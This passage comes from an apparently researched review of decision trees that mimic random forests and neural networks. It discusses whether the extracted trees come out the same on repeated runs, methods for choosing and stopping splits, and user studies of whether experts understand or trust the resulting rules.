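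Suppose 1,000 cases give p = 0.20 and the tolerance is 0.05. The two Z values are 0.84 and 1.645, so the required number of cases is about 3,800. If the splits are so close that p = 0.45, it is about 171,000. The first estimate of p is rough, so the procedure usually takes several rounds. No number of cases can settle an exact tie, so the researchers set a cap and take whichever split is ahead at that point.

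### How often the same tree came back

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on eight data sets, using a random forest as the teacher. They grew 100 trees from each forest, with up to five splits on a branch, a tolerance of 0.1 and a cap of 500,000 cases per split. For comparison, they also grew trees from a single fixed sample nine times the size of the training set. They counted two trees as the same only if all their inputs and thresholds matched. This is stricter than the Rand index in the 2023 comparison, which only measures whether trees group cases alike.

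| Data | Fixed sample: different trees | Fixed sample: most common tree | Adaptive: different trees | Adaptive: most common tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 1 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate model crashes | 100 | 1 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 2 | 6 | 69 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 100 | 1 | 9 | 68 |
| White wine | 100 | 1 | 25 | 30 |
| Abalone | 93 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Red wine | 100 | 1 | 26 | 18 |
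| Cars | 70 | 7 | 41 | 13 |

The fixed-sample trees matched the forests about as well as the adaptive trees did, so a reader could not have told from a fidelity score that nearly every run gave a different tree.

The depression data contain 836 people's answers to 88 questions, along with clinical diagnoses. The most common tree needs at most five answers and agrees with the forest 90% of the time. Although there were few patients, some splits used all 500,000 artificial cases. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the best splits were practically indistinguishable because there were so many questions and answer thresholds to choose from. They propose choosing from a short list of splits instead.

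**The COMPAS data** cover 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, but the researchers trained the teacher, a forest, to predict reoffending itself. The tree, again with up to 500,000 cases per split, first separates defendants by number of prior offences and then by age. On the fourth level, it splits a group of 918 defendants by whether they are African American.

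Zhou and colleagues wanted a stable tree that people could examine for racial bias, but they don't report how often this tree recurred. The p-value of 0.015 they list for the race split comes from a separate test of whether the forest's predictions vary within that group, so it doesn't show that another run would split on race again.

On several data sets, near ties kept the method from producing the same tree consistently. For cars, the most common tree appeared only 13 times, and for white wine, two trees appeared 30 and 28 times. In such cases, showing only one tree would be misleading.

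Whole trees are also harder to reproduce than single rules. A tree of this size can have 31 splits. If each split has an independent 95% chance of recurring, the whole tree recurs about 20% of the time, whereas a rule that depends on five splits recurs about 77% of the time. It therefore makes sense to report how often each rule recurs as well as how often the whole tree does.

### Knowing when to stop

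Zhou and colleagues also designed a stopping rule to keep the tree from copying random quirks of the teacher's training data. Because a random forest averages many trees grown on different subsamples, statisticians can estimate how much its predictions would vary with new training data. The rule tests whether the predictions within a node differ by more than this estimate. If they don't, further splits would probably fit noise.

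In a simulation where the true function was a single step, the researchers trained 500 forests on separate data sets. The stopping rule allowed the correct first split in all but three trees and no further splits in any tree. On the depression and COMPAS data, the trees reached their maximum depth before the rule took effect.

The stopping rule needs an estimate of the teacher's uncertainty, and Zhou and colleagues knew of few such results for other models. The test for choosing a split works with any teacher, including a neural network. Neither the rule nor the test shows whether a retrained teacher would lead to the same tree, a question they left for future work.

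### Comparing whole trees

Zhou, Xu and Hooker compare complete trees instead of testing one split at a time. They grow 100 candidate trees from separate artificial samples and group those that use the same inputs in the same positions, ignoring thresholds. They compare the best tree from each group on a shared sample, and increase the sample size until the choice of best tree is reliable.

With random forests as teachers and trees of depth three, the most common structure appeared in these shares of 100 runs:

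| Data | Single sample of 1,000 | Split-by-split method | Whole-tree method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 44% | 80% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | 11% | 14% | 94% |

The 14% probably understates how consistent the split-by-split method can be. In the 2018 experiment on breast cancer, it gave the same tree in 69 of 100 runs, even though the trees were larger and their thresholds also had to match. That experiment had a cap of 500,000 cases, compared with 100,000 in the later test, and used different artificial cases.

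Some of the instability in the breast cancer trees may not matter much to a doctor. Without stabilisation, the top split switched between the radius and the perimeter of the cell nuclei. These are almost perfectly correlated, so rules based on either would pick out much the same tumours. For the same reason, a tree that always splits on radius is no evidence that the forest doesn't use perimeter.

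On the breast cancer data, the whole-tree method added no stability at depth seven, because too many different trees performed almost equally well.

### Distillation decision trees

Lu and Lee prove that a split converges to the best input value as the number of artificial cases grows, provided that there is a single best split, the cases are drawn uniformly at random from the allowed range, and the search is greedy.

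They acknowledge that the chosen split can keep alternating when several are equally good, but consider this rare in practice and harmless, since any of them would do. It is harmless for prediction but less so for interpretation, because the 12 trees at the start of this section are equally accurate, yet half of them suggest an interaction that doesn't exist.

They also give an approximate 95% interval for the best threshold. With 1,000 cases and an input between 0 and 1, it extends 0.0015 on either side of the estimate. They checked it on a teacher with one abrupt step, where the best threshold is easy to find. The interval looks much too narrow for smooth teachers. If the teacher returns its input x, the best split is at 0.5, but the estimate from ordinary variance reduction has a standard error of about 0.29/√n, where n is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, a 95% interval would have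 to extend about 0.018 on either side, 12 times as far.

Lu and Lee's algorithm repeats the search for a split instead of relying on this interval. At each important node, it draws a fresh sample and finds the best split, typically 100 times. It then uses the input selected most often and the most common threshold for that input. How often each input is selected and how widely its thresholds vary show how stable the split is. In a simulation with a random forest as the teacher, eight of the nine splits used the same input every time, and the ninth did so 97% of the time. To save computation, Lu and Lee repeat the search only for the upper splits and grow the lower parts of the tree in the ordinary way. They recommend the method for small teachers rather than deep networks.

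### Evidence from neural networks

The 2024 journal version of *Approximation trees* includes a test on a neural network with only five hidden units. On breast cancer data, drawing more cases again reduced the number of different trees. Trees from a fixed sample were slightly more stable than with a forest as teacher, probably because the network's outputs were close to 0 or 1. This suggests that the method can help with neural networks, but such a small network is a very easy case.

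*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) notes that when all of a tree's splits are trained at once, changes near the top can greatly alter the decisions lower down. With enough splits, building the tree in stages brought its performance closer to the teacher's, but performance doesn't show whether training again would produce the same splits.

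In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a tree copies the decisions of a language model. The system accepts a rule only after the model's decisions have agreed with it in more than one episode, and makes the rule more specific when a decision contradicts it. This is a sensible check on each rule, but each contradiction adds a split on the first feature that differs between two cases, so a different sequence of cases could still produce different rules.

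Repeating the extraction matters for large trees too, such as Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees. Distance to the nearest target accounts for 18% of the splits and the number of drones in communication range for 12%, and the researchers offer these frequencies as an audit trail. An auditor should first check that the frequencies stay similar when the trees are grown from another 100,000 decisions.

### Replacing the network or explaining it

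Zhou and colleagues distinguish between using a tree to replace the original model and using it to explain that model. If a clinic screens patients with the five-question tree, the branch a patient follows is the reason for the result, even if the choice of questions depended partly on chance. Another run might have produced different questions, but that wouldn't make this explanation false.

Chance differences between runs matter much more if the clinic keeps using the original model and shows the tree only as an explanation. A doctor may assume that the model relies most on the tree's first question, when another run would have put a different question there. Rules meant to explain a network should therefore reappear when someone repeats the procedure.

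### Stable rules that are still wrong

A rule can come out the same every time and still describe the network incorrectly. In the earlier six-input example with correlated inputs, a tree grown from enough cases will always split on x₁ first. The rule "the prediction is higher when x₁ = 1" would therefore be stable, even though raising x₁ while holding the other inputs fixed lowers the output.

Stability also depends on how the researchers draw the cases. Zhou and colleagues stay close to real cases, while Lu and Lee cover the whole range of each input evenly. The mix of cases affects which split scores best, so the two approaches could produce different trees for the same network, even if each produces the same tree every time.

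Covering the inputs evenly can also produce stable rules about cases that hardly exist. The Boston tree that copied the forest predicts a lower price for larger homes in poorer neighbourhoods (about $25,500) than for smaller homes in better-off ones (about $26,300). Lu and Lee report that the tree's main splits are stable, but those larger homes make up only 1.2% of the real observations, or about six out of 506. They rightly warn that this result has little practical importance.

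## Whether domain experts find the rules useful

A rule can be faithful to the network and come out the same every time but still be useless to a coach or a doctor. Researchers have measured usefulness by whether people find a fault in the model, understand the rules, trust the model, or make better decisions. Few participants in these studies were practising experts in the model's subject. Most were students or data scientists, including many whom the papers call domain experts.

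### Finding a fault

Sun and colleagues showed ice hockey experts a tree that mimicked an early version of their hockey network. The experts noticed that the tree split frequently on event duration, which conflicted with what they knew about the game. The researchers then found a leak in the code that calculated duration, which gave this input information it shouldn't have had. They don't say what the information was, but a duration measured up to the next stoppage in play, for example, could reveal that a goal had caused the stoppage. Duration isn't among the ten most important inputs in the final hockey tree for shots, which is consistent with the leak having been fixed.

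The episode shows that a tree can lead experts to a real fault that the developers had missed, but not how often this happens. Sun and colleagues don't give the number of experts, and they had no comparison group that looked for faults without the tree. They also don't report how many sound splits the experts objected to, or whether the experts overlooked other faults. If nine out of ten objections revealed no fault, the tree would still be useful, but checking the objections would take much more work.

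Sun and colleagues also write that the problem would have been "almost impossible to spot" without an interpretable model, which seems too strong. The leak made duration correlate highly with the network's outputs, so a table of correlations would probably have revealed the leak too, and the experts might have objected to that table just as quickly. They reacted to how often the tree used one input, not to a combination of conditions. The episode is therefore good evidence for showing experts which inputs a network depends on, but weaker evidence for showing them if-then rules.

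In another case, the combination of conditions did matter. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) built a decision tree to mimic a random forest that classifies patients as high or low risk for type 2 diabetes. One part of the tree, which applied only to patients over 50 with high cholesterol, predicted low risk for those with any of several diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and high risk for the rest.

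A physician interviewed by the researchers said that these diagnoses have no known link with diabetes. He or she suggested that they were a sign of a recent visit to a doctor, who might also have recommended ways to prevent diabetes. The data fitted this explanation. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visit had a significantly higher risk than those with one. A clinic that relied on the forest might therefore stop preventive care for patients who were benefiting from it.

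A ranking of inputs would not have shown this pattern, because none of the diagnoses in this part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most influential inputs. Abdominal pain, for example, had a correlation of 0.008 with high risk across all patients, but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. Both correlations are weak, but the difference suggests an interaction with age and cholesterol, which the four-query check could confirm.

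Bastani and colleagues picked this tree at random, and repeated extractions gave somewhat different trees. Two trees shared 52% of their nodes on average when each split used 2,000 artificial cases, and 67% when it used 20,000. But they also found the pattern in the forest and in the patient data, so it doesn't depend on one tree. The main weakness is that the evidence comes from one physician's reading of one subtree. The forest was also a poor model, with an F₁ score of 0.24. This score combines the share of high-risk patients that a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

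The same researchers grew a tree to mimic a forest trained on a different healthcare provider's patients and noticed that the two providers recorded diagnoses differently. At the original provider, 30% of patients had the code for unspecified high blood fats and only 2% had the one for the mixed type, compared with 18% and 19% at the other provider. A model that relied on one provider's codes could easily make mistakes at the other. However, counting the codes would have revealed this difference without the tree.

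### Understanding the rules

Bastani and colleagues also ran a controlled test with 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. Each student answered five questions about diabetes risk using a tree with 31 nodes, and matching questions using a *rule list*, in which the first rule that fits a patient determines the prediction. To apply a rule from the list, the reader has to check that no earlier rule fits. The students were more accurate with the tree, although it was much larger than the list (p = 0.02).

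In one question, participants had to work out which part of the model mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. With the tree, 91% answered correctly, compared with 65% with the rule list, where only the first three lines were relevant. In a tree, the reader can follow one branch and ignore the others.

The students also answered three questions about a controller for Cart Pole, this time using a 15-node tree and an unordered set of rules. One question was whether the controller's action depended on the cart's position, which in theory it shouldn't. It did, probably because the simulation always started from a similar position, so the controller could use position as a stand-in for velocity. Anyone who answered correctly had found a fault in the controller. The students did at least as well with the tree as with the rules, but the difference wasn't significant.

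The questions were about what was true "according to the decision tree", so they tested whether students could read the tree. Bastani and colleagues queried the forest directly to find out whether the answers also held for it. The tree's answers all matched the forest's on four of the five diabetes questions, compared with three for the rule list.

The researchers left out one question because it asked for neither a prediction nor the effect of a change. It was probably the one about which patients a stop-smoking programme should target to reduce diabetes. The expected answer was the group for which the tree used smoking in its prediction. But smoking may affect the forest's predictions for other patients too, so a student could get this question right by making an inference that the tree doesn't support.

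These results apply to small trees. A tree with 31 nodes has only 16 leaves, compared with hundreds in the hockey tree for shots.

In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) tested a new way of drawing rules that puts all the conditions on the same input in one column. The participants were 24 student volunteers with some experience of machine learning, and the rules described a model that predicts whether people will default on a loan. After a tutorial and some practice, the students answered ten questions, such as which rule a node represents or which node covers the fewest applications. At least 22 of the 24 students answered each question correctly, and 97% of all answers were correct.

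The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the new drawing is easier to read than a plain list or an ordinary tree. The questions were also easy. Students had to find or read off information, and no question asked whether the effect of one input depends on another.

Earlier comparisons that Yuan and colleagues summarise disagree on the best format. One found that people did best with tables. Another found that structured text beat both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions that matched an action, and a third found that trees worked better than tables for following conditional logic. The best format probably depends on the question people need to answer.

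Someone can also predict a model's decisions without knowing its rule. In an experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants received explanations of an AI system that were correct to varying degrees, then tried to predict the system's decisions and state its rule. Among those given fully correct explanations, 23 predicted the decisions with at least 80% accuracy. Only 12 of these 23 stated the right rule, while nine stated a wrong one and two reported no pattern.

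When the explanations were 85% correct, 17 people stated the right rule, but only eight of them reached 80% accuracy in their predictions. Only four people identified the rule when the explanations were 70% correct, and only two when they were 55% correct. The researchers treat the stated rules as an exploratory measure, and the experiment is only indirect evidence about mimic trees. Still, it suggests that tests of understanding should ask people for the rule as well as for predictions, and that readers can cope with a few errors in an explanation but not with many.

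#### What practitioners did with the rules

Yuan and colleagues also observed seven practitioners from a banking company, six of them data scientists or researchers and one a software engineer. In sessions of 90 to 120 minutes, the practitioners used an interactive tool to explore the rules of a loan model and prepare a summary of its behaviour, thinking aloud as they worked. They raised 63 questions, and the researchers sorted 53 of these into seven types:

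| What the practitioners wanted to know | Questions |
|---|---|
| Which rules have a certain property, such as a high error rate | 11 |
| How an input affects the prediction | 11 |
| What leads to a given prediction | 10 |
| Which inputs matter most | 6 |
| What happens if a threshold changes | 6 |
| Whether another set of rules, such as a simpler one, would work | 6 |
| What leads to errors | 3 |

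The practitioners almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at a time, although the tool also showed longer rules. Most often they looked at the effect of a single input. Two conditions are enough to describe an interaction between two inputs, but not one that changes with a third input. Some of the rules for the simulated drones have 15 conditions, far more than the rules these practitioners used. Yuan and colleagues wonder whether this reflects a general limit of human reasoning, but seven people using one tool is too little evidence to tell.

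The practitioners often wanted to set their own thresholds and see how the prediction changed, which would be a step towards querying the model directly, but the tool didn't allow this. Those who knew the subject well tended to use the rules to test a hunch, while the others explored whatever stood out. The hockey episode fits this pattern, since the frequent splits on duration looked wrong only to people who knew the game.

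For *DeforestVis* (2023), Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues interviewed five people with five to seven years of experience in machine learning, including two data analysts and an assistant professor. In sessions of about an hour and a half, they demonstrated their tool and let the interviewees try it on heart disease data. One of the analysts complained that copying a model with trees soon produces so many rules that examining each one is almost impossible.

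DeforestVis tries to avoid this by using *decision stumps*, which are trees with only one split. Each stump casts a weighted vote for a class, and the class with the larger total wins. On a data set of benign and malignant tumours, 11 stumps matched the original model completely and three matched it in over 97% of cases. A diabetes model was harder to copy. Eight stumps matched it in just over 90% of cases, and the most faithful copy matched it in about 96%.

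However, stumps can't show how inputs act together. Each stump tests one input and the votes are added, so the total contains no interactions. The predicted class depends on whether the total is above or below zero, so it can still depend on a combination of inputs, but no single stump contains that combination. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues suggest that examining simple copies can help developers detect interactions, but examining individual stumps can't. Making the rules short enough for the analyst who complained removes the combinations that a larger tree's rules might have shown.

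The interviewees liked the tool, though two of them found it hard to learn and another thought users might need to know how the stump-growing algorithm works. Their praise is weak evidence of usefulness, because they had no specific task to complete and the tool's developers conducted the sessions. None of the interviewees was a doctor, although the data were medical. The paper's example of a hospital analyst who uses the rules to prepare findings for doctors is invented.

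Sokol and Flach (2020) argue in *LIMEtree* that long rules also make it hard for readers to tell how each condition affects the prediction. They suggest letting readers switch individual conditions on and off. For example, a reader could hide or reveal one part of a picture and see how the prediction changes. This would answer the kind of what-if question that the bank practitioners wanted to ask.

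### Trusting the model

Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that a misleading explanation can have perfect fidelity, then tested whether such explanations affect trust. Their 47 participants were all law students, although the paper calls them domain experts. Sixteen claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, and the other 31 claimed at least some familiarity.

The students first said which inputs a model for bail decisions should and shouldn't use. They unanimously rejected race and gender. They most wanted it to use the defendant's previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The model in the experiment used race and gender but neither of those two inputs.

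In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model itself or one of three rule-based explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
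| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the rules, and the students' stated reasons confirmed this. The most faithful of the three explanations produced the least trust, so fidelity can't explain the results. The students also trusted the model despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

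Students who saw Explanation 3 were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw the model itself (88% versus 9.1%). This ratio is imprecise because the 41 participants were divided among four conditions, with about ten people in each. Only one of the 11 people who saw the model itself trusted it, and if one more had, the ratio would have been about half as large. Still, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people.

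Explanation 2 had more encouraging results. It revealed that the model used race and gender, and the students who read it distrusted the model about as much as those who saw the model itself. So rules can help people reject a bad model, but only if they include the inputs that make it bad. The experiment can't show how often ordinary mimic trees leave out such inputs, because the researchers chose which inputs each explanation contained. The rules also weren't branches of a tree, although they had a similar if-then form.

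Six other students from the same pool could explore different explanations interactively, for example by asking for separate rules for each race or gender. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that letting readers ask about specific inputs could protect them from a misleading explanation, provided they know which inputs to ask about.

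In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, participants rated how much they agreed that an explanation had increased their trust in a model's predictions, on a five-point scale with zero as neutral. On average, they agreed slightly for all three types of explanation. Rules had the lowest average rating, 0.30, compared with 0.37 for *counterfactuals* (changes to the case that would alter the prediction) and 0.54 for *attributions* (a score for each input's contribution).

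These ratings don't show that attributions are better than rules, because they don't measure whether the extra trust was justified. In the bail study, the explanation that raised trust most was the most misleading one. A good explanation should raise trust in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, found that rule-based explanations often made non-experts rely more on an AI system's predictions, even wrong ones.

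### Deciding better

An explanation that makes people follow a model more often can improve or worsen their decisions, depending on how accurate the model is. For example, a doctor choosing between two diagnoses might follow a network's advice in 75% of the cases where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong. If seeing the network's rules led her to follow it every time, she would choose correctly more often only if the network was right in more than two-thirds of cases. Below that level, she would make more mistakes than before.

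| Network's accuracy | Doctor's correct decisions out of 100, without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 80 |
| 60% | 65 | 60 |

The rules help the expert when she uses the better network and harm her when she uses the worse one, but she learns nothing from them about when a network is wrong. A test that used only the better network would make the rules look useful.

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared people's decisions before and after they saw an explanation in predictive process monitoring, where a model forecasts the outcome of a business process already under way. Rule-based explanations barely changed people's task scores, which were 2.27 before and 2.23 after, but they made people more confident in their decisions. When the model appeared highly accurate, confidence after the explanation was 4.07 with rules, 3.97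 with counterfactuals and 3.61 with scores for the importance of each input. Greater confidence without better decisions is a reason for caution, because confident people may be less likely to check for mistakes.

The results for doctors are more positive, but they come from medical imaging, where explanations usually highlight parts of a picture or show similar cases instead of giving rules. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, identified 34 studies that measured the effect on clinical decisions. Of these, 23 reported better diagnoses and four found no significant change in accuracy. In one study, example-based explanations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians used an AI system that highlighted important parts of the image, though some of that gain may have come from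 the system's prediction rather than the highlighting. In a third, no emergency physicians changed their diagnoses after seeing the AI system's predictions.

A limited search found no study that measured whether practising experts make better decisions with rules from a mimic tree. Such a study would have to compare experts who see only the network's prediction with experts who also see the rules, since otherwise any improvement could come from the prediction. It should include cases where the network is wrong, to test whether the rules help experts notice, and cases where the tree and the network disagree, because an expert who relies on the rules could then reject a correct prediction or accept a wrong one.
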